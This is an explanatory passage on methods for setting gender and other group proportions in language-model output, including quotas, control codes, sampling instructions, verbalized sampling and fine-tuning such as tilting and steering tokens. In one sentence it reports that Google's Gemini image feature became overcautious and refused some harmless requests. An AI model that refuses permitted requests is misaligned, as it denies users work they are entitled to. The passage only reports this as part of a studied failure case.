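When a user wants many stories at once, the software can choose a set from a larger batch of drafts. Suppose the user wants ten nurse stories, five of them about men, and the model makes 90% of its nurses women. The software needs 50 drafts on average to get five stories about men. A fixed batch of 50 has at least five only 57% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes about 90 drafts. The software can then pick the five best stories about women and the five best about men. Even if the ranker prefers typical stories, it cannot change the proportions, because it only compares stories about the same gender.

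Small detector errors can leave the output skewed. Suppose the detector mislabels 5% of the stories about each gender. Of 1,000 drafts, 900 about women and 100 about men, it labels 140 as about men, but 45 of those are about women. If the software fills half its quota from these 140, the log shows equal shares while women are 66% of the nurses. With a 1% error rate, they would be 54%. Pronouns make gender fairly easy to detect in a story, but a detector that infers race or religion from names will make more mistakes, and mistakes distort the shares most when one group is rare.

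Stories for which the user specified the nurse's gender should not count towards the quota. Hospital and war stories may need separate counts, since opposite skews would cancel out in the total. But if the categories are too narrow, most will contain too few stories to reveal a skew.

A language model could help find patterns that nobody thought to count. The models in Le Jeune and colleagues' study often identified a harmful association when the researchers described it to them, so a model that processed a hundred stories together might detect that nearly all the nurses were women. Developers would still have to choose the target and keep the log. A company can do this for an assistant that runs on its own servers, but not for a model that people download and run separately, because no one sees all of that model's outputs.

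## Control codes and written instructions

A control code comes before the text, so it affects the model's probabilities from the first word, whereas a filter works on text the model has already written. Developers of today's assistants use written instructions in much the same way as control codes. Codes and instructions can both correct the proportions in a set of outputs, but usually only if something outside the model sets how often each one appears.

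### A label before each text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, described a language model of that name with 1.63 billion parameters, which they built at the software company Salesforce. They trained it on 140 gigabytes of text and put a code for the source, such as Wikipedia, books, product reviews or a section of the forum Reddit, before each stretch of text. Nobody had to label anything by hand, because the developers already knew where each text came from. The model learned

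P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

which is the usual product of small predictions, except that every prediction now also depends on the code c. Users choose the code when they request a text. After the opening "A knife", the code for horror produced a scene with a screaming woman, and the code for reviews produced a customer's praise for a sharp tool.

After each control code, the model copies the proportions in the texts that carry that code. If women are 95% of the nurses in the books and 80% of those in the news articles, a well-trained model will make 95% of its nurses women after the code for books and 80% after the code for news. A user can therefore choose between the skews of different sources, but can't get equal shares unless some source already has them.

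### A code for harmless text

A code can also describe quality. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) split 1.95 million documents into sentences and had a classifier score each one for toxicity. They put a marker meaning good or bad before each sentence and trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, on this text. When the model generated text, they started every output with the marker for good.

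The average toxicity score of the model's outputs was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. The model was still trained on the toxic sentences, and it did as well as an ordinary model on tests of general ability, while a model trained on filtered text did worse. Introducing the markers only in the last half or the last tenth of training reduced toxicity less.

The marker affects the nurse stories as a per-output check would, but the classifier's labelling rates replace the pass rates. If women are 90% of the nurses in the training text, and the classifier labels 95% of the texts about women and 97% of those about men as good, women's share falls to 89.8%. A code for "not toxic" is a pointwise constraint and leaves the proportions almost unchanged. It can also reproduce the classifier's mistakes about minorities, even though no software blocks a draft.

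### Codes that name the attribute

Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Queens are Powerful too*, used codes for gendered words. They worked with LIGHT, a collection of dialogues in which paid online volunteers played characters in a fantasy world. Of the gendered words in the collection, 73% were male. The character descriptions included a farmer's wife who called herself loyal but not very attractive, and a mother of eight who always managed a happy smile. Three people checked each description for offensive content. Just over 2% of the descriptions were flagged by at least one checker, but nobody flagged these two or the other examples of gender bias that the paper lists.

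The researchers sorted the replies in the dialogues into four groups by the gendered words they contained, and trained a model with a code for each group. In the test set, 61% of the replies had no gendered words, 27% had only male words, 8% had only female words and 5% had both. A model trained without codes exaggerated the skew. The model used male words nearly 78% of the time even where the human reply had only female words. One of its replies was "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

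Dinan and colleagues got the best results by combining the codes with gender-swapped dialogues and new dialogues written to be less biased. In Abigail's place, the combined model replied that she was the queen's daughter. A classifier rated 10.4% of its replies offensive, compared with 14.3% for the model without codes and 13.0% for the human replies. Changing the code greatly changed how many male and female words the model used.

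In the main comparison, however, the researchers gave the model the code that matched the human reply, so the human text determined how often each code appeared. At those frequencies, replies with only male words would still be 3.6 times as common as replies with only female words. The codes also describe vocabulary rather than roles, so a reply about a wife who cleans all day fits the code for female words.

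A code that names the attribute therefore moves the choice to whoever picks the code. Suppose a share k of requests for nurse stories carry a code for a woman and the rest carry a code for a man. If the model follows the first code in a share a of cases and the second in a share b, then

women's share = k × a + (1 − k) × (1 − b)

If 90% of users choose the code for a woman and the model always follows the code, 90% of the nurses in its output will be women.

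### Drawing the attribute outside the model

A program can pick the code instead. Before each story, it draws "man" or "woman" at random with equal odds and adds the result to the request, for example as "The nurse is a man." If the model's stories always match the request, half the nurses will be women on average, whatever the training text contained. To match the share of women among American nurses, the program would draw "woman" 87.8% of the time.

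This takes one draft per story, while random rejection takes five in the nurse example. It should also work for a model that never makes a nurse a man unless told to, whereas rejection cannot correct such a model. The program can draw several attributes at once and doesn't need training examples of every combination. If the model sometimes fails to follow the instruction, the developer can change how often the program draws each attribute. For example, if the model always follows "woman" but follows "man" only 90% of the time, women will be 55% of the nurses. Drawing "woman" 44% of the time would bring their share to half.

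Current models seem to follow such instructions well. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) had models write short paragraphs about people in 50 occupations, with prompts that usually stated the person's gender. The researchers read 200 random texts from each model, and all followed the prompt. With no failures in 200 texts, the true failure rate could still be up to about 1.5%, but that would move an equal split by less than one percentage point.

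Stating the gender can change other parts of a story, though. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a text of blanks, not necessarily from left to right. The researchers removed gendered words and trained a classifier to distinguish stories generated with a stated gender from the model's ordinary stories about people of that gender. The words that most distinguished the stated-gender stories described the character ("good", "married") or a daily routine ("wakes", "breakfast"). Choosing the gender at random and placing it in the blank text before the model filled in the rest did not cause this shift.

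Drawing the gender also corrects only how often women and men appear. If the model makes its male nurses more ambitious than its female ones, it will still do so, and readers will see more examples of the difference.

A program can also vary something less specific than gender. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different kinds of answer after different "mode tokens", which are a modern relative of control codes. It also describes an earlier method that uses random strings to add variety. More variety does not necessarily bring the shares of women and men closer to a target.

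### Why "make half of them men" fails

Today's closest counterpart to a control code is the system prompt, text that the developer places before every conversation and users usually don't see. Control codes work because the developer trained the model on labelled text, but a system prompt is written in ordinary language and depends on the model's general ability to follow instructions. A program could insert a randomly chosen gender into the system prompt for each conversation, but it is simpler to write one permanent instruction, such as "When you write about nurses, make half of them men."

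Every conversation then starts with the same instruction and no record of the others, so the model has no information about whether the last nurse was a woman or a man. It could still reach the target by giving each gender a probability of one half, just as a thousand people who each toss a coin get about 500 heads without consulting one another. The instruction fails because assistants are bad at choosing between two options with equal probability.

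Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this with GPT-4o in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They repeated each request 200 times in separate calls at a temperature of 1.

| Request in each call | Answers over 200 calls |
|---|---|
| A with 70% probability, B with 30% | A every time |
| Option 1 or option 5 with 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | Option 1 every time |
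| Three options with 50%, 30% and 20% | The first option 98% of the time |
| A fair coin toss | Heads 85% of the time |
| A random whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 in 78% of calls |

The second request combines a pointwise constraint with a distributional one. GPT-4o never chose a forbidden option, a rule it could follow one answer at a time, but it did not split its answers equally as instructed. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages in the first request, it gave B every time, so it was using the instruction, but only to decide which single answer to give. An instruction to make half the nurses men might produce only women or only men.

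Raising the temperature would not help much. For some requests, the model's most likely answer was more than a million times as probable as the next. At a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, the ratio would still be about 1,100 to 1. Rewording the request in six different ways also failed. Giving the model a step-by-step procedure for random sampling failed too, because the procedure began with a "random" number that the model had to generate itself.

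These tests used letters and numbers instead of people, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But five other families of assistants also chose some numbers more often than others, and the problem extends to occupations. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* reports that, in all four models tested, stating the target share in the prompt did worse on average than giving no instruction. An assistant that can run programs could use a random number generator, but this would again draw the attribute outside the model.

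### When a model sees its earlier answers

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, tested whether a record of earlier answers helps. They asked eight models the same question 30 times in separate conversations, and then 30 times in a row in one conversation. For each answer, they calculated

B-score = share in separate conversations − share in one conversation

A high score means the model gives the answer much less often when its earlier answers are in the conversation. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o gave 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations but about 10% in a single conversation, the rate expected by chance.

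The improvement was smaller when the question did not ask for a random choice. On random-choice questions, the share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 77% to 29%, close to the 25% expected with four options. On "subjective" questions, it fell only from 89% to 68%. One subjective question asked the model to describe a mathematician as male or female, which is much closer to asking for a story about a nurse than to asking "Randomly choose: male or female".

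Vo and colleagues also used BBQ questions whose given facts don't determine an answer, but removed the "can't answer" option. Averaged over four models, the share of the more common answer fell from 94% to 77%.

They interpret an answer that stays common as a genuine preference of the model, and one that becomes rarer as a bias. This distinction doesn't help with skew between groups, because readers still see mostly female nurses when that answer is classed as a preference.

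Seeing earlier answers also helps the model only within one conversation, but the thousand nurse stories go to different users. Software could add a record of recent stories to each new prompt, but this would require the same log that a filter with a running quota needs. With that log, the software could choose the next nurse's gender itself instead of relying on the model to balance the numbers.

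### Several answers in one reply

When one request asks for ten nurse stories, five of them about men, the ten stories form a single output. The requirement is then a pointwise constraint, which a checker can test by counting. Models are much better at this than at producing the same split across ten separate requests. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of examples or for the probabilities themselves in a single call, the average error was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. When they asked for one answer per call, the average error was between 0.43 and 0.52.

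Verbalized sampling uses this ability, but the prompt does not specify the proportions. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to write five responses to a request, sampled from "the full distribution", and to give a probability for each. Software can then draw one of the five according to those probabilities.

Their explanation for why this helps starts with the people who rate answers in post-training. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. If the reward includes this preference with a weight of α, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, the best possible model for equally good answers is

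p(x) ∝ a(x)^(1 + α/β)

where a(x) is the original model's probability. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, to 0.5 if α equals β. A request for one story therefore tends to get the most typical story. Zhang and colleagues argue that a request for several stories with probabilities gets the most typical *list*, which is closer to the variety in the original training text.

In one example, the model had to continue the words "Without a goodbye". Ordinary requests produced three stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes from her partner's home. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star in the universe and a disc jockey who collapses during a song. Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, according to an automatic measure.

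Verbalized sampling is not clearly better than asking for many answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on simple questions with many correct answers. With 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. Llama 8B covered slightly more with verbalized sampling (93.8%) than with a plain list (92.4%).

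For group-level skew, the larger problem is that verbalized sampling tends to recover the distribution in the training text. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet name American states with probabilities, the average result closely matched how often the states appeared in a large collection of web text. If women are 90% of the nurses in the training text, perfect verbalized sampling would make 90% of the nurses women. That would improve on a model that had collapsed to making every nurse a woman, but it would still reproduce the skew of the text.

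The result also depends on how the software picks from the list. Suppose the model writes four stories about female nurses and one about a male nurse, and gives the story about the man a probability of 10%. Men will be 10% of the nurses if the software follows the probabilities, but 20% if it gives each story an equal chance. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that asks only for responses with probabilities below 10%. This may produce more male nurses, but nobody has chosen how many.

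### Blanket requests for diversity

An instruction to be "diverse" doesn't specify which attribute should vary or in what proportions. Cao and colleagues asked for diverse profiles, but women still made up at least 85.8% of the nurses from every model. People given such an instruction can also produce skewed results. Dinan and colleagues asked volunteers for "strong and diverse descriptions" of new characters and gave a female adventurer as an example, but the volunteers created three times as many men as women.

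A general push for diversity can also go too far, as it did with the image generator in Google's Gemini app in February 2024. The generator was built on Imagen 2, an image model rather than a language model. Three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped it from generating people because some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

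Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But according to Raghavan, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". If a user asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, the picture should show that. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the biased and offensive responses were "completely unacceptable".

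Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed the model itself or added instructions to users' requests, so the case doesn't show which method is riskier. Either way, Google applied a goal for the whole set of pictures to requests that already specified who to show. The mistakes were visible in individual pictures, so checking each picture against its request could have caught many of them.

A program that draws a nurse's gender at random could make the same mistake. If a user asks for a story about a nurse called Maria, or about nuns who nurse the sick in a medieval convent, the program should not draw a gender. It first has to check whether the request leaves the gender open. It can check each request separately, because the wording of the request is usually enough to tell.

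## Fine-tuning towards a target distribution

A program that draws the nurse's gender before each story helps only where someone runs it. Fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities, so the correction applies wherever people use the model. But most fine-tuning against bias teaches a model what a good answer looks like, and a model can learn that without changing how often it writes about women or men. To set those proportions, developers need a training goal that depends on them.

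### A small set of good answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI showed that fine-tuning on a small amount of text can change how a model answers sensitive questions. They chose eight topics, including health, terrorism and injustice, and wrote down the position a model should take on each. On human appearance, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with these positions. Ten of the questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", covered subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly, and the other 70 covered history, science, technology and government policy.

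OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior* gives the size of the fine-tuning dataset as about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight GPT-3 models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on this dataset. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia.

They then asked 40 new questions, 34 of which had no close counterpart in the training set, and had three people rate each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the intended position. For the largest model, the average rating rose from 2.86 to 3.93 on abuse and violence and from 3.20 to 4.56 on health. Before fine-tuning, the largest model had the highest toxicity score of the eight, and afterwards it had the lowest. The control passages also reduced toxicity, but by less.

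Solaiman and Dennison did a rough check of how the models described groups. They reused the earlier GPT-3 test, with prompts such as "She was very", and noted the most common descriptive word for each group. In the largest model, the word for White people changed from "supremacist" to "Canadians" after fine-tuning, and the word for men changed from "hero" to "computer". Some of the new words suggested new skews, such as "heterosexual" for Muslims. The smallest fine-tuned model still produced "terrorism" for Muslims. They did not report how often each word appeared, and nobody counted how many of the nurses or engineers in the models' text were women.

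The method suits questions that have a good answer. A rater can tell from one reply whether it treats beauty as subjective, so that requirement is a pointwise constraint. But if the writer had added a story about a nurse, making the nurse either a woman or a man would have been acceptable. Eighty such stories would have taught the model whatever proportions of women and men they happened to contain.

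### Training a model to match a tilt

Khalifa and colleagues trained a model towards chosen proportions. They started with a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, and they set a target of 50%. Their exponential tilt multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by a fixed weight, which they estimated from a sample of the model's texts. To get from 7.4% to equal shares, the weight has to be 92.6/7.4, or about 12.5.

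The tilt says how probable each finished biography should be relative to the others, but a language model has to choose one word at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model to imitate the tilt. Their algorithm draws a biography x from a sampling model q, which at first is the original model, and raises the copy's probability of writing x in proportion to

P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the original model's probability for x times the tilt's weight. At the start, q is the original model, so this ratio is 12.5 for a woman's biography and 1 for a man's. In a thousand biographies, the 74 about women then have a total weight of about 926, the same as the 926 about men, and the copy moves towards an even split. Whenever the copy gets closer to the tilt than q is, it replaces q as the sampling model. Once 35% of the sampled biographies are about women, each of them needs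 only about 1.9 times the weight of a man's. Training then relies less on a few heavily weighted texts.

The extra weight on texts about women disappears as their share approaches the target, whereas a fixed reward for such texts would keep pushing the share upwards. Korbak and colleagues describe the ratio as a reward that changes with the model. When the model matches the tilt exactly, the ratio is the same for every text, about 1.85 in this example, so neither group gets extra weight.

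Even when the model already matches the tilt, the algorithm still raises the probability of each text it draws. These changes cancel out on average but make training noisy. Korbak and colleagues subtract from the ratio the constant value it has at that point, so that no text changes a model that already matches. In their experiments, this made training more stable and brought the models closer to meeting their constraints.

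Khalifa and colleagues also trained a model to maximise P(x) instead of matching it. In a test where the goal was very positive text, the model learned to write the most probable sentence, a message thanking readers for supporting journalism, and all 10,000 samples were that sentence.

The table gives some of the results for biographies. In the last experiment, every biography had to be about a scientist, and half had to be about women.

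| Experiment | Requirement | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement | Women | 7.4% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Four professions at once | Science | 1.5% | 20.1% | 40% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 31.6% | 40% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 11.9% | 10% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10% |
| Scientists only | Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 100% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 28.8% | 50% |

The paper's text gives the first result as 35.6%, not 36.7%. Either way, the share of women rose almost fivefold but stayed well below half.

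### Why the share of women fell short

Part of the shortfall may come from the estimate of the tilt's weight. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting the weight once the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single requirement allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. If the search started from the original model, it could have stopped when the tilted distribution reached about 40% women. Training would then have missed that 40% target by only three or four points.

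This can't explain all the results, because the share of biographies about scientists ended 20 percentage points below its target. The copy must also have imitated the tilt imperfectly. Only 15 in a thousand of the original model's biographies were about scientists, so the algorithm had few examples to learn from at first, and each carried a large weight. In the paper's other experiments, which had only pointwise constraints, the models were still improving when training stopped.

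Khalifa and colleagues then tested whether ordinary fine-tuning could do better on the simple requirement that every text contain the word "amazing". They spent about 48 hours drawing a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word, and used most of them as training examples. When the model was best at predicting texts it had not trained on, only 56% of its outputs contained "amazing". With further training the share rose, but the model increasingly memorised its examples. A small model evidently has trouble ensuring that a word appears somewhere in a text. An even split between women and men should be easier, since one early pronoun can determine whether a text is about a woman or a man.

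### Steering tokens

*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* reduces the problem to one choice that the model makes before it answers. The model has a "steering token" for each attribute value, such as one for men and one for women, and it writes one of them first. These tokens resemble control codes, except that the model itself draws one at random. Training has to give the tokens the right probabilities and make the answer follow whichever token the model draws.

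For the probabilities, the researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target shares and the model's shares:

L = Σ tᵢ × ln(tᵢ / qᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the target share for token i, and qᵢ is the probability that the model gives it. With an even target, the loss is 0.51 if the model gives one gender a probability of 90%, 0.02 at 60%, and zero at 50%. Unlike an average reward, this loss can have its optimum at an even split.

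To tie the answer to the token, they add a second loss, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which raises the probability of examples marked desirable and lowers that of examples marked undesirable. The desirable examples consist of a steering token followed by a matching answer, in the target proportions. The undesirable examples consist of a different token followed by an answer that matches that token.

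The tests covered 39 occupations, 25 from British statistics and 14 from American ones, and used four Qwen and Llama assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The main question was a version of "What is the gender of the [occupation]?" For gender, the target was either an even split or the actual split in the workforce. For race and the mood of a text, the target was always an even split.

The researchers compared their method with plain fine-tuning on example answers in the target proportions, two kinds of written instruction, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is a common preference-training method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The table shows the mean absolute error, averaged over the four models and, for gender, over both countries.

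| Method | Gender, even | Gender, workforce | Race, even | Mood, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or training | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Prompt states the target shares | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Prompt says to follow real statistics | – | 0.27 | – | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Steering tokens | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
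| *If every answer were the same* | 0.50 | – | 0.32 | 0.44 |

With an even gender target, steering tokens did no better than plain fine-tuning. Errors for individual models and countries ranged from 0.05 to 0.09 with plain fine-tuning and from 0.05 to 0.10 with steering tokens, and each method had the lower error in four of the eight comparisons. Both were close to the best possible result, because with the 100 answers the researchers drew per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would have an error of about 0.04 by chance.

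Plain fine-tuning works here because the model copies the shares in the examples, which the developer has made equal. It also has to learn only one rule, which applies to every occupation.

Steering tokens did clearly better than plain fine-tuning on workforce targets, which require a different figure for each occupation. In plain fine-tuning, each example answer is only "male" or "female", so a model needs many of them to learn that women are 21% of software developers. The Kullback–Leibler loss supplies the 21% directly every time the occupation comes up. In three of the eight comparisons with workforce figures, plain fine-tuning moved the model further from the target.

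Removing one loss at a time from the two Qwen models supports this account. Without the loss on token probabilities, the error for British occupations with an even target rose to 0.50 in one model and 0.24 in the other. Without KTO, the errors for even gender targets stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, but most errors for workforce targets grew considerably.

The researchers also trained models on the British occupations and tested them on the American ones. With workforce targets, steering tokens had errors of 0.08 to 0.10, so the models had not simply memorised a figure for each job. With even targets, steering tokens did better than plain fine-tuning on both Qwen models and worse on both Llama models.

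### Why DPO gave every answer the same gender

With an even target, DPO had an error of 0.500 for all four models in both countries, meaning that all 100 answers about an occupation gave the same gender. The researchers explain that preference training optimizes for a single best response, whereas an even split requires two responses to stay equally likely.

The arithmetic of DPO bears this out for workforce targets. Suppose a share t of the training pairs prefer the answer "female" and the rest prefer "male". DPO's penalty is then lowest when

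new odds = old odds × [t / (1 − t)]^(1/β)

where β is again the strength of the tie to the original model. For software developers, t is 0.21. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds of "female" fall to about two millionths of what they were. DPO therefore removes nearly all the women even if training works perfectly, and in the researchers' results for American software developers, women's share did fall to 0%.

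With an even target, however, t is one half and the multiplier is 1, so perfect training would keep the model's old odds, without balancing them or collapsing them onto one answer. The collapse must have come from the training process, probably because DPO does so little to correct a drift towards one answer. If a model drifts from 50/50 to 99.3% against 0.7%, its average DPO penalty rises only from 0.693 to 0.724 at β = 0.1, while the penalty in plain fine-tuning would rise from 0.693 to 2.51. GX-Chen and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they rewarded a model equally for answering 1 or 2.

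DPO could undo a correction. When the researchers replaced KTO with DPO but kept the loss on token probabilities, each Qwen model still had an error of 0.50 in one of the two tests where the target was an equal gender split.

### Stories barely changed

When the researchers asked for a short story about a day in the life of someone in each occupation, none of these methods brought the genders close to an even split. The average error was 0.34 without training, with steering tokens and with plain fine-tuning, which corresponds to about 84% of the characters in a typical occupation having the same gender. DPO had pushed the direct answers to a single gender, but its error in stories was 0.33, so it had little effect there either.

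The researchers suggest that a model's existing associations are harder to override in a long text. That explanation seems incomplete, because models follow a plain instruction such as "The nurse is a man" almost every time. If the model drew both steering tokens equally often and followed them as reliably as that instruction, half the nurses would be men. The training may not have taught the model what the tokens mean for a story. The undesirable training examples also pair each token with an answer that fits it, so the training never marks a mismatch between token and text as wrong.

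Steering tokens did lower the error for the mood of a story in all four models. In the smaller Qwen model, it fell from 0.30 to 0.13.

A developer who wants balanced stories could train on the stories themselves and count the results, or go back to using a program to pick the gender at random and stating it in words. Outside developers may have no other option, because adding steering tokens requires access to the model's weights and vocabulary.

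### Equal and real-world targets

Shrestha and Srinivasan also found that equal shares were easier to reach than shares that matched workforce figures. They used 225 American professions and a loss that, like the one for steering tokens, measures the divergence between the model's shares and the target. They calculated the shares from the probabilities of gendered words in short template sentences instead of sampling answers. They tested each model on professions and sentences that they had not used to train it.

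In three older BERT-type models, which fill in missing words, training towards equal shares removed more than 98% of the divergence, while training towards workforce figures removed about 60% to 67%. A model can reach equal shares by ignoring the profession, but to match the workforce it has to estimate a separate figure for each profession it has never trained on.

Professions held mostly by men started furthest from the workforce figures, so they could have dominated the training. To prevent this, Shrestha and Srinivasan divided the loss for each group of professions by a running average of that group's loss. This helped the other groups in some models but changed the overall result by less than three percentage points. It also made the largest BERT model more than 50% worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding a loss that rewarded accurate word prediction reduced that decline to between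 21% and 28%.

They also trained two Llama assistants, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, towards workforce figures. The divergence fell by 54% and 57%, and the models remained almost as good at predicting ordinary text. For professions dominated by men, it fell by 62% in the larger model. A fall of that size can still leave a model well short of the target. In an occupation that is 90% male, it would move the model's share of men from 50% to about 68%.

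Both Llama models had looked balanced before training because the measure does not detect strong preferences for a single word. The training therefore had to create differences between professions that the measure had missed, although such models show many of these differences when they write freely. A developer would need to sample stories from the trained models to find out whether their proportions had moved towards those of the workforce or past them.

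### What remains inside the model

Fine-tuning can also change what a model writes without removing the association behind it. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) studied this in three assistants with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples from five collections of bias tests, then had them continue sentences such as "My friend is a nurse". For each occupation, they subtracted the share of continuations about a man from the share about a woman, so a score of −1 means every continuation was about a man.

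In Llama 3.1 8B, the score for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17. That could mean that 41.5% of the electricians were now women, or that 17% of the continuations were about a man and the rest mentioned no gender, since a neutral text scores the same as a balanced pair. The continuations did become more neutral overall, so the models had at least partly learned to avoid gender rather than to write about women and men equally often.

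Bouchouchi and colleagues then tried two more realistic tasks. After fine-tuning, the average difference between occupations fell from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading exercises for people learning English, but it did not fall in bedtime stories. A story about one person is hard to write without "he" or "she", so a model that has learned to leave gender out may use them in its old proportions. In the steering-token study, too, progress on short tests did not carry over to stories.

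They also examined the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text internally. They compared pairs such as "woman" and "man" to find the direction in which these numbers differ by gender, then measured where each occupation lay along it. Before fine-tuning, nurses and librarians lay towards the female end, and electricians and programmers towards the male end. Afterwards the occupations were in much the same order and somewhat closer together, but still further apart than along most random directions.

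The models use this information when they write. When Bouchouchi and colleagues removed it from the original Llama model's calculations, the average difference between occupations fell from 0.44 to 0.08, about as much as with fine-tuning. They also found that some prompts brought the stereotypes back in the fine-tuned models.

An association that remains after fine-tuning can be useful. Without an association between nurses and women, a model couldn't correctly answer that most nurses are women, and a developer may want that answer while still wanting half the nurses in the model's stories to be men. But the association can still affect the model's output on any task that the training did not cover.

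Tests of other assistants are consistent with this. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that safety training suppresses stereotypes in tasks that look like bias tests but not in others. On one question-answering task, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the stereotyped answer in about 16% of the cases it answered, well below an even split. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. On explicit questions about race, the rate of biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1% after post-training. On indirect tests, however, the post-trained model linked "black" with guilt and weapons more often than the base model did, apparently because it treated "black" and "white" as colours rather than as possible references to race.

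### Attributes, combinations and larger models

All the methods that set proportions need a list of attributes before training begins. Khalifa and colleagues' method needs a feature that a program can compute from each text, and steering tokens need a token for each value of an attribute. If nobody lists disability, the training has no target for it, though its proportions may still change.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) gives some evidence of such side effects. The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to avoid gender bias alone, then tested them on nine sensitive attributes. Average accuracy rose by 3.7% to 14.5%, depending on the model, and the other attributes improved along with gender. But the tests measured accuracy rather than proportions, and a side effect on proportions might not be an improvement.

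A developer who thinks of another attribute later can keep the earlier work. Khalifa and colleagues show that a tilt can start from an already tilted distribution. They expect that training could also resume from the existing model, but they did not test this.

Combinations of attributes are harder to correct than single attributes, as they are when developers rebalance the training text. For example, women might be 90% of the nurses and 10% of the engineers in a model's output. Reweighting that output with one weight for women and another for nurses can change the overall share of each, but it leaves the odds ratio between gender and occupation at 81 to 1. To change that ratio, the developer has to add a separate requirement for female nurses, and many combinations will be too rare in the model's output to provide training examples.

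The prompts in these experiments also did not specify a gender. Developers would have to add prompts that do, such as one about a nurse called Maria, with a target of 100% women.

None of these experiments set proportions in a model with more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models could be easier to correct, since fine-tuning on Solaiman and Dennison's small set of answers had the most effect on the largest version of GPT-3. They could also be harder to correct, since Springer and colleagues found that larger models lost more variety in post-training.
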